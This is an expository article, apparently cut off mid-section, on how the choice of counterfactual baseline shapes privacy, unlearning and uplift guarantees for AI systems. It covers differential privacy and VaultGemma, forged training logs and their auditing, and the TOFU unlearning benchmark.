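# How the choice of counterfactual baseline shapes safety guarantees for AI systems

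## What a counterfactual baseline is

A counterfactual baseline is an imagined alternative with which a developer, researcher or regulator compares a real AI system. The alternative may be another model, such as one never trained on a certain book, or a state of the world, such as one in which the public never had the system. Many safety claims depend on such a comparison because there is no natural zero from which to measure the harms in question. A language model will answer some questions about toxicology whatever its developer does, and a persistent reader could find many of the same answers in a library. Someone who says that a model "has forgotten" a patient's file, or that it "adds little" to the danger of a chemical attack, is comparing it with an alternative, and the claim is hard to assess until they specify that alternative.

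The word "baseline" has another use in penalties for an agent's side effects. For example, *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) compares the state of the environment with the state it would be in had the agent done nothing.

### Training as a random procedure

Training a model on a dataset involves chance. The developer starts from random parameter values and feeds in the data in a random order, so two runs on the same dataset usually produce slightly different models. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, write this as Θ_S ~ Train(S), meaning that the model Θ_S is one draw from the distribution of models that training on the dataset S can produce. A comparison between a real model and the one that other data would have produced should therefore be based on whether the two training procedures produce similar models with similar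 frequency. Requiring the two models to be identical would be too strict, since even a second run on the same data would probably fail that test.

Much of the formal work concerns a developer who has to remove some training data. Let D be the full dataset. The *forget set* F is the data that must go, and the *retain set* R = D \ F is all the data that stays. A *reference model* is a baseline that is itself a model, and the usual one here is the model that results from training from scratch on R. (Machine unlearning is the attempt to reach something like it without paying for the retraining.) A guarantee then takes the form

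Dist(real system, baseline) ≤ τ

where Dist is some measure of difference and τ is the *tolerance*, the largest difference at which the guarantee still holds. If τ is zero, the two distributions must coincide, which Yoon and colleagues describe as rarely attainable for large models. One widely used relaxation has two numbers, ε and δ. Take any collection of possible models. The chance that the real procedure ends in that collection may be at most e^ε times the chance for the baseline procedure, plus δ, and the same must hold with the two procedures exchanged. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, an outcome that has a 10 per cent chance under the baseline must have a chance of between about 9 and 11 per cent in reality.

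The inequality also applies to claims that involve no second model. For example, the real system can be a group of people who work with a model, and the baseline can be a group who work without it. Dist is then the gap between their average scores.

### Four choices behind every guarantee

An inequality of this form has no definite meaning until we specify what the alternative world leaves out, what it keeps the same, how to measure closeness, and who builds or estimates the alternative.

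*We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) illustrates how a model's behavior can depend on which data is left out of training. In its example, a dataset consists of shapes, and the forget set contains one star and two circles. A model trained on everything else still classifies the two circles correctly, because many other circles remain in the data, but it gets the star wrong, because few other stars remain. A model trained on no circles or stars at all is assumed to fail on all of them. Both are reasonable readings of "a model without this data", the first narrow and the second broad. A person who asks a company to delete their records has the narrow reading in mind, while a developer who wants to remove dangerous knowledge has the broad one. The broad reading is difficult to apply in practice because nobody may be able to list every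 training example that belongs to the subject.

The conditions that the alternative keeps the same get less attention. Tschantz, Sen and Datta (2017), in *Differential Privacy as a Causal Property*, imagine Ada and her son Byron, who are thinking of joining a health survey about a genetic disease. Differential privacy is a proved limit on how much one unit of data can change the distribution of outputs. If Ada's entry in the database changes and Byron's stays the same, differential privacy bounds the effect on the survey's result. If Ada's actual disease status changes, Byron's entry may change too, because he inherits from her, and the effect on the result can be up to twice as large. Ada is different in both cases, but the limit for a single entry applies only when the other entries stay the same.

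Trials with people raise the same issue. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes an eight-week laboratory trial in which both groups had the internet on computers and phones that the study supplied. One group also had language models and some training in using them. The comparison therefore measures the combined effect of the models and the training, which may be what a policymaker wants to know, but it does not isolate the effect of the models.

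Closeness can also be defined in several ways. Yoon and colleagues allow it to be measured between two models' parameters or between their behaviour on some set of prompts. They object to scoring a model only by its failures on questions about the forget set, because a model that refuses every such question gets a perfect score, whereas a retrained model might well have answered a few. *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth* (Cho, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) tests several removal methods more strictly, for both language models and image generators. Its measure compares the probabilities that two models assign to samples the models generate, so it covers the whole range of outputs instead of a fixed list of answers. Methods with nearly optimal scores on the usual measures failed to match the model that had never seen the data, and many of them produced models further from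 it than the original model was before any removal.

Retraining a large model to check a claim about it is often too expensive. Yoon and colleagues accept substitutes, such as a smaller retraining study or a copy of the model saved before the forget set was added, provided that the developer states what the substitute does and does not approximate. *Reference-Guided Machine Unlearning* (2026) uses a more remote substitute, the original model, which was trained on the forget set, and queries it only on held-out inputs. The hypothesis is that its average response to unfamiliar material resembles what a retrained model would do. For language models, often nobody knows how the retrained model would behave. Liu (2024), in *Machine Unlearning in 2024*, asks how a model should describe Joe Biden, if not as a politician. It might answer at random, make a confident error or guess correctly from context,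 and a measured distance can vary widely depending on which of these the evaluator assumes.

### What went into the model and what people have

Some baselines change part of the model's training data and leave the outside world as it is, so the comparison isolates the influence of that data. Others leave the training alone and take the model away from people or replace it with an older tool, which isolates the effect of access.

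Claims about *uplift* belong to the latter kind. Uplift is how much better people do at a task with a model than without it. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), an Amazon-led study, defines it for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as the increase in a non-expert's ability to plan or carry out an attack "relative to public tools alone". The framework requires a study to specify the kind of actor, what information the actor already has, the scope of the attack, the scoring, and the rule for deciding whether a difference is material. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as a main term because the word presupposes an improvement. Its glossary lists three possible comparators (work without AI, work with a legacy tool,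 work with a different AI system) and notes that researchers also use "baseline" for a measurement of the same participants before the trial starts, which cannot replace a control group.

Companies face a similar choice when they estimate marginal risk, the risk that a model adds to a stated baseline. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, lists several possible baselines, including the actor having no AI model at all, human performance, the world at an earlier date and the company's own previous model. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) points out that for many risks it is unclear whether the baseline should include current AI systems, and if so whether it should include the company's own systems or only those of its competitors. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*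 reviewed company policies and found that developers are inconsistent about whether they compare with a world before modern AI or with one that already contains the most dangerous models available.

Evidence about a model's training data does not settle how much access to the model helps someone, or vice versa. A model trained on no virology papers might still help a novice by reasoning well from general textbooks, while a model trained on all of them might add almost nothing for someone who already has an equally good model.

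### An invented example

The following numbers are invented. A test has 100 multiple-choice questions on a hazardous subject, with four options each, so guessing yields 25 correct answers on average. A developer's model answers 70 correctly. A version retrained without one document, which its author has withdrawn, answers 69, and a version retrained without any material on the subject answers 30. A novice scores 40 with a search engine, 62 with last year's model and 65 with the new one.

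| Comparison | Difference | Claim about the new model that the difference supports |
|---|---|---|
| Model against the model without the document | 70 − 69 = 1 | The withdrawn document has almost no effect on the score |
| Model against the model without the subject | 70 − 30 = 40 | Most of its knowledge of the subject comes from training material on the subject |
| Model against guessing | 70 − 25 = 45 | It knows a good deal about the subject, whatever the source |
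| Novice with the model against novice with a search engine | 65 − 40 = 25 | It helps a novice considerably, compared with a world without such models |
| Novice with the model against novice with last year's model | 65 − 62 = 3 | It adds little to what a novice could already get from AI |

All five claims are true of the same model, but a reader who hears only "1 point" or only "3 points" could easily conclude that the model is safe. The 1-point figure is relevant to a promise made to the document's author. It isn't evidence that the model lacks hazardous knowledge, since other documents evidently contain the same information. The 3-point figure doesn't rule out a large danger either, because last year's model could already contribute most of that danger.

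The value of a precaution in this example also depends on the comparison. If the developer filtered the whole subject out of the training data, the model's score would fall by 40 points. A novice's score would fall by 25 points if the novice used the search engine instead, and by 3 if the novice could still get last year's model.

If repeated retraining without the document gave scores from 67 to 71, a one-point gap would be within the normal variation between runs. Models with similar totals can also differ in which questions they answer correctly. The retrained model might miss four questions that only the withdrawn document could answer and get three others right by luck, which would also give a score of 69. An evaluator who compared the models question by question would see the document's influence, which the totals don't show.

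### Loosening a guarantee

Raising the tolerance is the most obvious way to weaken a guarantee, but changing the baseline can also weaken it and is harder to notice. Guarantees often compare the real system with a set of alternatives, called the *reference class*. The strength of such a guarantee depends on whether the system must be close to some member of the class or to every member.

If the real model only has to be close to one member of the class, the test is whether the minimum of Dist over the class is at most τ. Adding a member can lower that minimum but never raise it, so a larger class gives a weaker guarantee. In the invented example, suppose the tolerance is 5 points and the class contains only the model without the subject. The real model fails because its distance from that model is 40. If the model without the one document is added to the class, the same real model passes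 because its distance from the new member is 1.

If the system must be close to every member of the class, the test is whether the maximum of Dist is at most τ. Enlarging the class can then only make the guarantee stronger. With the same tolerance, the real model passes when the class contains only the model without the document and fails once the model without the subject is added. Differential privacy has this structure, since its limit must hold for every pair of databases that differ in one record. Extending it to databases that differ in k records is a stronger requirement, so the tolerance generally has to be loosened. Triantafillou and colleagues note that the standard bound for k records is kε instead of ε.

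Loose wording can enlarge a class of baselines without any formal change to the definition. *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) requires the unlearned model to resemble, in distribution, what "a suitable retraining procedure" would produce from the retained data. On its own, that phrase allows any procedure that someone could defend as suitable.

*System-Aware Unlearning Algorithms* (Lu, Sekhari and Sridharan, 2025) explicitly allows more counterfactual baselines than the usual definition of unlearning. The usual definition compares the system after deletion with one trained on all the remaining data. The paper's definition requires only that the system look as if it had been trained on some subset S′ of the original data, minus the deleted records. Suppose a developer trains on a small random sample, discards the rest of the data, and responds to a deletion request by retraining on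 what is left of the sample. This procedure fails the usual definition, because training from scratch on all the remaining data would have involved drawing a new sample of full size. It meets the paper's definition, because an attacker who breaks into the system would find no trace of the deleted records.

Lu and colleagues' definition also limits this loosening by requiring the developer to fix S′ before any request comes in and use the same S′ for every possible set of deletions. Because the choice of S′ cannot depend on who requests deletion, they can prove that the remaining part of S′ reveals no more about the deleted records than the full remaining dataset would. If the developer could pick a new S′ after each request, there would be a larger class to choose from, but that proof would no longer apply.

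## Differential privacy: the model trained without one record

In 1977 the statistician Tore Dalenius proposed that access to a statistical database should not let anyone learn anything about a person that they could not have learned without it. The baseline is a world in which nobody can consult the database. In *Differential Privacy* (2006), Dwork proved that no useful database can meet this standard and proposed a different baseline, the same database without one person's record. Developers now use Dwork's baseline in the privacy guarantees they give for some language models.

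### Why no useful database can meet Dalenius's aim

In Dwork's example, a person's exact height is a secret. Someone already knows that the radio presenter Terry Gross is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman. Once a database publishes the average height of women of each nationality, that person can work out Gross's height. This is true whether or not Gross is in the database, so staying out of it would not have protected her.

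The proof generalizes this example. A useful database gives people answers they could not have predicted, and those answers can serve as an encryption key. Suppose someone who knows the data derives a random-looking string from the answers, say 0110. They combine it with a secret, 1011, by writing a 1 wherever the two strings differ and a 0 elsewhere, and give the result, 1101, to an attacker. The attacker learns nothing from 1101 alone, because every four-digit secret is still possible, but with the database they can derive 0110, combine it with 1101 and recover 1011. Adding noise to the published answers does not necessarily prevent this, because cryptographic tools called fuzzy extractors can recover the same key from slightly different versions of the answers.

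Encryption can achieve the equivalent of Dalenius's aim because the recipient has a key that the eavesdropper lacks, but a database's legitimate user may also be the attacker. Dwork and Naor (2010), in *On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases*, concede that the attacker in the proof is "arguably contrived" and do not think researchers should give up on limiting disclosure. They argue that any useful release can expose someone if the attacker has the right background information, so a workable definition must account for such information.

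A medical study that finds smoking causes cancer is the usual example of what the newer baseline permits. An insurer who knows that a certain man smokes may raise his premium because of the study. The study has then harmed him, and by Dalenius's standard it has also breached his privacy, because the insurer could not have drawn the conclusion without it. Dwork's standard does not count this as a breach, because the study would have reached the same result without his record, and he may never have taken part. This concession is deliberate, since a definition that ruled out such harms would also rule out most of what makes medical statistics worth collecting.

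*Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees*, written for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is the official US account of these issues. NIST published the final version in March 2025 (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025). The earlier draft (Near and Darais, 2023) describes the baseline as an "off-grid world" in which the person lives in a remote cabin and nobody knows that they exist. This picture is helpful but slightly overstates what the baseline removes, because the formal baseline removes only the person's own record and leaves other people's records unchanged, as in Tschantz and colleagues' example of Ada and Byron.

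### The definition in numbers

Let M be a random procedure, such as training a model. Two datasets D₁ and D₂ are *neighbours* if they differ in one unit of data, for example one person's record. M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every pair of neighbours and every set S of possible outcomes,

Pr[M(D₁) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D₂) ∈ S] + δ

Researchers call ε the privacy loss or, when they add it up over several releases, the privacy budget.

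ε limits how much an attacker can learn from a model about whether the developer trained on a particular record. When an attacker who suspects this examines the model, the odds on that suspicion change by the ratio between the two probabilities in the definition, which is at most e^ε if we ignore δ. With ε = 2, the ratio is at most about 7.4, so a suspicion of 50 per cent (odds of 1 to 1) can rise to about 88 per cent (7.4 to 1), and a suspicion of 1 per cent (1 to 99) can rise to about 7 per cent (7.4 to 99). These limits hold even if the attacker has every other record in the dataset. With ε = 0.1, the 50 per cent suspicion could rise only to about 52.5 per cent. With ε = 10, there is hardly any limit, since the same suspicion could rise to 99.995 per cent.

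Near and Darais report a consensus that ε ≤ 1 gives strong protection in most cases. They add that many real deployments use values between 1 and 20, and that experiments have sometimes found little meaningful privacy towards the upper end.

The δ term allows for rare events in which the limit on the ratio fails. In an extreme case described by Near and Darais, a procedure that picks one of n people at random and publishes their data in full can still satisfy the definition as long as δ is greater than 1/n, so a small ε is reassuring only if δ is far below 1/n. They advise designers to avoid building on (ε, δ) where possible and to use one of several newer variants that do not permit this kind of failure. Results in those variants can be converted to (ε, δ) afterwards, but the same guarantee can convert to different pairs. In one of their examples, it converts to ε = 1.45 with δ = 10⁻² and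 to ε = 4.39 with δ = 10⁻²⁰. A company that reported only the first ε would seem to offer much better privacy than one that reported only the second.

### Groups of records

The definition covers one unit at a time, but a limit for several units follows from it. Let D₀ be a dataset and D_k the same dataset without k of its records. If we remove the records one by one, each step leads from a dataset to one of its neighbours. With δ = 0, applying the definition at each step gives

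Pr[M(D₀) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D₁) ∈ S] ≤ e^(2ε) · Pr[M(D₂) ∈ S] ≤ … ≤ e^(kε) · Pr[M(D_k) ∈ S]

So the limit grows exponentially with the number of records. The table shows the consequences for ε = 2 when the attacker suspects that the developer used either all k records or none.

| Records | Largest change in the odds | A 50% suspicion can rise to | A 1% suspicion can rise to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.4 times | 88% | 7% |
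| 2 | 55 times | 98% | 36% |
| 3 | 403 times | 99.8% | 80% |
| 10 | 485 million times | over 99.9999% | over 99.9999% |

At ten records the bound guarantees almost no protection, since even a suspicion of one in a million could rise to 99.8 per cent without violating it. These ceilings follow from ε alone, and an analysis of the noise in a particular training run might well prove a lower one. Dwork regarded the loss of protection for large groups as natural, because statistical databases are meant to reveal facts about large groups. This loss of protection also limits the use of differential privacy for deletion. Benarroch, Atif and Cappé (2026) point out in *Counterfactual Certification for Sequential Unlearning with Long-Run Performance Guarantees* that differential privacy covers a single deletion request without further work, but gives weaker guarantees as requests accumulate if the baseline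 excludes all the deleted data.

### VaultGemma

The best-documented language model of this kind is Google's VaultGemma, which has one billion parameters. When *VaultGemma* (VaultGemma Team, 2025) introduced the model, it was the largest open-weight language model trained with differential privacy from the start. No developer appears to have released another model pretrained this way since.

Its unit of privacy is a sequence of 1,024 tokens (word fragments), or very roughly 750 English words. The guarantee is ε ≤ 2.0 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. The team trained the model for 100,000 steps, each on a batch of about 518,000 sequences. To achieve the guarantee, the training procedure computes a parameter adjustment for each sequence, shortens any that exceed a fixed length, and adds random noise before averaging them. This limits how much one sequence can change the model at each step, and the noise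 helps to hide that change. Large batches are essential because they dilute the noise, and the team chose short sequences partly to make such batches practical.

VaultGemma's training data contains 13 trillion tokens, which would make about 13 billion sequences. If n is the number of sequences, 1/n is about 8 × 10⁻¹¹, so the δ in the guarantee is about as large as 1/n rather than far below it. A procedure that picked one training sequence at random and published it would satisfy the published ε and δ. VaultGemma's training adds noise at every step and does not work like that, but we know this from the method, not from ε and δ alone.

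Differential privacy substantially reduced performance. The table combines results from the VaultGemma Team and *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026), which used FActScore, the percentage of factual statements in a model's text that are correct. OpenAI released GPT-2 in 2019.

| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science questions) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
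| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| TriviaQA (recalling facts) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |
| FActScore, AI topics | 43.2 | 51.9 | 27.7 |
| FActScore, science topics | 39.5 | 50.4 | 39.1 |

The VaultGemma Team concludes that private training currently yields models about as useful as non-private models from roughly five years earlier. The largest relative loss in the table is in recalling facts, which makes sense because clipping and noise tend to suppress facts that appear in only a few sequences.

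However, the table doesn't isolate the loss in performance caused by private training. The team calls Gemma 3 1B the "non-private counterpart", but VaultGemma uses Gemma 2's data mixture and older training recipe, so the two models differ in other ways too. A cleaner baseline would be VaultGemma retrained on the same sequences without the clipping and noise, but the team reports no such model.

The team also tested whether the model repeats its training data. They took about one million samples from that data, gave the model the first 50 tokens of each and compared its continuation with the next 50. They counted a continuation as memorised if it matched exactly or differed by no more than 10 per cent. They detected memorisation in every earlier Gemma model but none in VaultGemma. This agrees with the guarantee but can't prove it, because an attack can only show that a privacy claim is false.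 The result is also much narrower than the guarantee. The test covers near-verbatim repetition in response to one kind of prompt, so it would not detect a model that had learned a private fact and expressed it in other words.

### Facts that appear in many sequences

Suppose that 50 training sequences contain the same fact. The baseline for any one of them is a model trained on the other 49, which would very probably learn the fact as well. The real model can therefore have learned the fact perfectly and still be as close to its baseline as the guarantee requires. Comparing it with a model trained on none of the 50 sequences requires the group bound. At VaultGemma's ε and δ, that bound guarantees nothing for groups of 13 or more sequences, because the group's δ term exceeds 1.

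Many documents in this dataset are repeated because the developers sampled higher-quality sources more often, up to seven times in the worst case but fewer than three times for most sources. The VaultGemma Team states that repeated sequences count as separate units. If a short document entered the data seven times, the general bound on its influence would be a factor of e^14, or about 1.2 million, instead of 7.4. A long document spans several sequences, so each repetition adds several units.

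Differential privacy therefore does little to stop a model from learning hazardous knowledge. Methods for growing a dangerous pathogen, if they are in the training data at all, are likely to appear in many papers, textbooks and forum posts, and differential privacy limits how much the model depends on any one of them. In the previous section's invented example, it would apply to the one-point effect of removing a single document, but it would place no useful limit on the 40-point effect of removing the whole subject.

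VaultGemma's poor recall of facts might make it less dangerous in practice, but this is a side effect that no bound guarantees, and it applies equally to harmless facts such as the capitals of countries. The VaultGemma Team hopes to narrow the gap in usefulness through better algorithms and larger models, and success would presumably bring back hazardous facts along with harmless ones.

### Choosing a smaller unit

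The size of the unit determines how much of a person's data remains in the baseline. Near and Darais consider this choice more important to real privacy, in many ways, than the value of ε. In their example, a coffee stand sells 632 pumpkin spice lattes in October, and one customer buys 610 of them. An attacker who knows everyone else's purchases wants to find out whether this customer bought fewer than 30 or more than 200. If the unit is one purchase, the two possibilities differ by many purchases and are not neighbours, so the guarantee does not prevent the attacker from telling them apart. If the unit is one customer, they are neighbours and the full protection applies. For the same reason, a guarantee for single taxi trips may not hide where a frequent passenger lives.

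Developers can overlook the difference because much of the theory assumes each person contributes one record. *Practical Considerations for Differential Privacy* (2024) describes this as a common and often implicit assumption that practitioners have to enforce themselves, since people often contribute many records in real data. The standard remedy is to keep at most k records from each person and discard the rest. But the noise must then grow in proportion to k, so the stronger baseline makes results less accurate. The remedy is also hard to apply to text from the web, because a developer often cannot tell which passages come from the same person, let alone which are about them.

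The wording around a guarantee can suggest a larger unit than the proof covers. The introduction to the VaultGemma report describes private pretraining as preventing undue influence by "any single document or user's data", but the formal guarantee is for a single sequence. It fully covers a document that fits into one sequence and appears in the data once, but it does not fully cover a person whose blog fills several hundred sequences.

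### Removing a record or replacing it

Even with the unit fixed, there are several ways to define a neighbour. One baseline omits the record, and another replaces it with a different one. Removal concerns whether someone took part, while replacement concerns what their record contains.

Replacing a record is equivalent to removing the old one and adding a new one, so a guarantee of ε for removal implies only 2ε for replacement, by the same reasoning as for a group of two. VaultGemma uses a variant of removal called "zeroing-out", in which an empty placeholder takes the place of the missing sequence and the dataset stays the same size. At ε = 2, an attacker who is initially 50 per cent confident that a sequence was in the data can become at most about 88 per cent confident. If the attacker knows that the sequence was there and considers two versions of it equally likely, the general bound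 of 2ε limits their confidence in either version to about 98 per cent. A developer can therefore halve the reported ε, or nearly so, by stating the guarantee for removal instead of replacement, without changing the model.

### Declaring the pretraining data public

A much larger change comes from leaving some training data out of the privacy accounting. Developers commonly pretrain a model on text or images from the web without any privacy protection, then fine-tune it on a sensitive dataset with differential privacy. The baseline is a model with the same pretraining but with one record missing from the fine-tuning data. If someone's data is in the pretraining set, both the real model and the baseline were trained on it, so the guarantee doesn't limit what the model reveals about them.

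The approach makes sense because a company that wants to learn from its users' chat messages has to protect their content, but the grammar of the messages is not secret, and the model can learn it elsewhere. The approach can also make private training much more accurate. *Position: Considerations for Differentially Private Learning with Large-Scale Public Pretraining* (Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini, 2022) compares results on ImageNet, a standard test of image classification. Without outside data, private training reached about 39 per cent accuracy at ε = 8. With four billion web images for pretraining, it reached 86.8 per cent at ε = 1, about as accurate as the best non-private model trained on ImageNet alone.

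Tramèr and colleagues nevertheless object to calling such models private. People post information for a particular purpose, such as contact details on a research paper, and sometimes others post it without their knowledge. If a model leaks that information, the developer can only reply that it was not in the data they had decided to protect. The researchers also doubt that the benchmarks support the claims of progress. Every category in CIFAR-10, a popular test for private fine-tuning, also exists in ImageNet, so a model pretrained on ImageNet has already learned to recognise the objects. Sensitive data, such as medical images, may resemble the public web much less. Finally, the approach works best with models too large for a phone, so users may have to send their private data to a company's servers. Tramèr and colleagues later noted that interest in small, powerful models had grown since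 the paper first appeared, which makes this objection less pressing.

The objection about labelling is sound as a matter of meaning, though it leaves the mathematics intact.

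## Deleting training data: the model retrained from scratch

A developer has to build differential privacy into training from the start. Most have not, so when someone withdraws a record, the developer has a model already trained on it. Machine unlearning methods are meant to bring such a model close to one retrained from scratch without the record. Researchers largely agree on this baseline, but it is less clear whether an outsider can verify that a developer has reached it. Several popular methods miss it by a wide margin.

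### Exact and approximate unlearning

As before, D is the full dataset, F the forget set and R the retain set. Write L(Θ) for the distribution of models that a random procedure can produce. A deletion procedure takes a trained model and a forget set and returns a new model Θ′. Yoon and colleagues define *exact unlearning* as

L(Θ′) = L(Θ_R), where Θ_R ~ Train(R),

for every D and every F. *Approximate unlearning* requires only that Dist(L(Θ′), L(Θ_R)) ≤ τ.

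Retraining from scratch is exact by definition, but it takes a lot of compute. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) describes another exact method, SISA, in which the developer splits the data into separate parts, trains one network on each and combines their predictions. Deleting a record then requires retraining only the network that saw it, which with ten equal parts takes about a tenth of the compute of a full retraining. The baseline also changes, because Train now means training ten small networks, which may be less accurate than one network trained on everything.

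Approximate methods change the finished model directly. In one, amnesiac machine learning, the developer stores the change that each batch of data made to the parameters and later subtracts the changes from batches that contained the deleted record. This is fast but incomplete, because the record also influenced the changes that later batches made, and those remain.

The definitions compare distributions because retrained models vary, sometimes considerably. Cho and colleagues trained three models on the same data with different random seeds, then asked each for the profession of a fictitious author's father, which was not in the training data. The probability of the answer "a professional videographer" was about 30, 6 and 0.2 per cent in the three models. For "a respected dermatologist in Taipei" it was 15, 41 and 18 per cent. A deletion method that reproduced one of these models perfectly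 would look inaccurate when compared with the others. A fair test is therefore whether the unlearned model can be distinguished from retrained ones.

It also follows that exact unlearning is a property of a procedure. A single finished model is not enough to determine which distribution it came from, since both may be able to produce it.

### Forged training records

Suppose a customer asks a company to delete a record, and the company falsely claims to have retrained its model without it. Thudi and colleagues argue that nobody can disprove this claim from the model's weights, because training on a dataset without the record could have produced the same weights.

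The customer might demand the training log, which lists the batches of data and the saved state of the model (a *checkpoint*) after each step. An auditor can recompute every step and accept the log if each result is within a small threshold of the next checkpoint. But the company can keep all the checkpoints from the original log and replace only the batches that contained the deleted record with others that would have changed the model in nearly the same way.

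A model with one parameter shows how this is possible. The model predicts y as w·x, and training reduces the squared error ½(wx − y)². Each step moves w in proportion to the gradient, (wx − y)x. At w = 1, the record x = 2, y = 1 has a gradient of (2 − 1) × 2 = 2, and the record x = 1, y = −1 has a gradient of (1 + 1) × 1 = 2. Both records move the model by the same amount, so a log that lists one in place of the other fits the checkpoints equally well. The substitution works only at w = 1. At w = 2 the gradients are 6 and 3, and the company would need another substitute.

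Real models have far more parameters, so exact matches are harder to find, but large batches make close matches easier for a forger to find. Each training step uses the average gradient of a batch of b records. If the records are drawn at random from one population, the chance that this average lies ε or more from the population's mean is at most σ²/(bε²), where σ² is the total variance of the gradients. With σ² = 1, ε = 0.1 and b = 1,000, the chance is at most 10 per cent. The average gradients of two independent batches are therefore within 0.2 of each other at least 81 per cent of the time.

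Thudi and colleagues extend this argument to whole logs and prove that forgery becomes almost certain as batches grow without limit. Their proof gives only a weak guarantee for batches of ordinary size. With the same numbers and a log of 100 steps, the guaranteed minimum chance of success is at most 0.003 per cent for batches of 1,000 and about 99 per cent for batches of a million.

They also tried to forge steps in practice, using a small network that recognises handwritten digits. For a step that had used a certain image, they sampled many batches without that image and kept the batch whose result was closest. With batches of 1,000 images, the forged result differed from the real checkpoint by about 10⁻⁶. When they restricted the search to 1,000 images, a sixtieth of the dataset, the difference was still below 10⁻⁴.

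"On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning" concludes that unlearning is well defined only as a property of an algorithm. A developer can support only the claim that it ran a particular deletion procedure, and it needs to run that procedure in a way that outsiders can audit. The paper compares this with differential privacy, which is also a guarantee about a procedure rather than about any one output.

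The argument depends partly on a looser baseline. Ordinary retraining on R draws its batches at random and would very rarely produce exactly the old model, so a company that does nothing fails the definition of exact unlearning. Its forged log meets the weaker condition that *some* sequence of batches from R leads to these weights, which widens the baseline from ordinary retraining to every possible run on the retained data. Thudi and colleagues accept that constraints on the training process would rule out such cases. But an outsider with one model and one log cannot tell how the developer chose the batches, so there is still a case for auditing the procedure. *zkUnlearner* (2025), one later attempt to supply the missing evidence, combines cryptographic proofs of deletion with defences against known forgeries.

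### How hard a forgery is to produce

Several researchers have since found that forging a convincing log is much harder than the original experiment suggested. *Unforgeability in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Baluta et al., 2023) gives conditions under which no other batch could have produced a particular training step. An auditor can check these conditions efficiently, and every checkpoint the researchers sampled met them, which rules out exact forgery at those steps. Baluta and colleagues also want auditors to accept no error, because the same hardware, software and random seeds should reproduce the same arithmetic.

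Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, consider this unrealistic when the original hardware is unavailable. Computers round the results of additions, so (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c), and graphics processors may add numbers in a different order on each run. An honest log will therefore show small errors too, so detecting forgery depends on whether forged steps have larger ones.

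Suliman and colleagues trained four small models (1,601 to 5.7 million parameters) and recomputed their training logs ten times. At the standard 32-bit precision, the largest error from recomputing an honest log was about 10⁻⁶. They then forged batches with the published methods. When they had to replace every record in a batch, the errors at 32-bit precision were at least 10,000 times the largest honest error. In bfloat16, a coarser number format that developers use to save time and memory, the ratio was about 100.

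Replacing one record in a large batch is easier because all the others stay the same. The errors then ranged from about ten times to nearly 100,000 times the honest level, but in bfloat16 with batches of 100, some were no larger than honest errors. The forger does better when the model already predicts the record well, because the record's gradient is then small and many other records can take its place. Early in training the gradients are large, and the forger often finds no good substitute. A record usually appears once in every pass through the data, so the forger has to succeed in the early passes as well as the late ones.

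This evidence is convincing against existing forging methods if the auditor sets the threshold well. Suliman and colleagues describe an auditor who measures honest errors of 10⁻⁸ on their own graphics card and uses that as the limit. A truthful developer with a different card could produce a log with errors of 10⁻⁶, which the auditor would reject. If the auditor raises the limit to 10⁻⁶, it reaches the error level Thudi and colleagues reported for their forgeries.

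A better forger might construct new records instead of searching through existing ones. Suliman and colleagues show that, for simple networks, finding a batch with exactly the right gradient means solving a system of linear equations, which may have infinitely many solutions. Most of these solutions are useless because the numbers do not form a valid image with a valid label. Suliman and colleagues conjecture, but have not proved, that finding a valid solution may be computationally infeasible even for logistic regression, one of the simplest models in use.

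*The Measure of Deception* (Dixit, Hui and Saab, 2025) calculates how rare suitable substitutes are. If a forger tolerates a gap of ε between gradients, the volume of the set of usable records shrinks at least as fast as ε^((d−r)/2), where d is the number of features in a record and r is the number of directions in which the record can change with little effect on the gradient. For linear regression r is 2, so with 100 features, a tolerance ten times smaller reduces the bound by a factor of 10⁴⁹. A forger does not choose records at random, so rarity alone offers no protection. Dixit and colleagues argue that the forger would need very unusual records, which an auditor could detect with statistical tests. That is plausible for artificial records, but less clearly so for the method of Thudi and colleagues, which uses real records from the retain set.

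All these defences require a full log with every checkpoint and batch, so someone who can only query the finished model has nothing to recompute.

### TOFU: a better score with the answers intact

Evaluators without a log have to judge a deletion by how the model behaves. TOFU, a widely used test for language models, consists of questions and answers about 200 fictitious authors. The evaluator fine-tunes an existing model on the whole set, applies a deletion method to 1, 5 or 10 per cent of it, and compares the result with a baseline model fine-tuned only on the rest. Because the authors do not exist, the model cannot have learned about them elsewhere. The baseline is practical to produce because the evaluator only has to repeat the fine-tuning.

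The comparison uses a *truth ratio* for each question in the forget set. This is the average probability the model gives to several wrong answers, divided by the probability of a paraphrase of the correct answer, with an adjustment for length. A model that knows the answer has a low ratio. The evaluator then uses a statistical test to assess whether the ratios from the unlearned and retrained models could come from the same distribution. The base-10 logarithm of the test's p-value is the *forget quality*. Zero is the best score, and −5 means that a difference this large would arise by chance about once in 100,000 cases.

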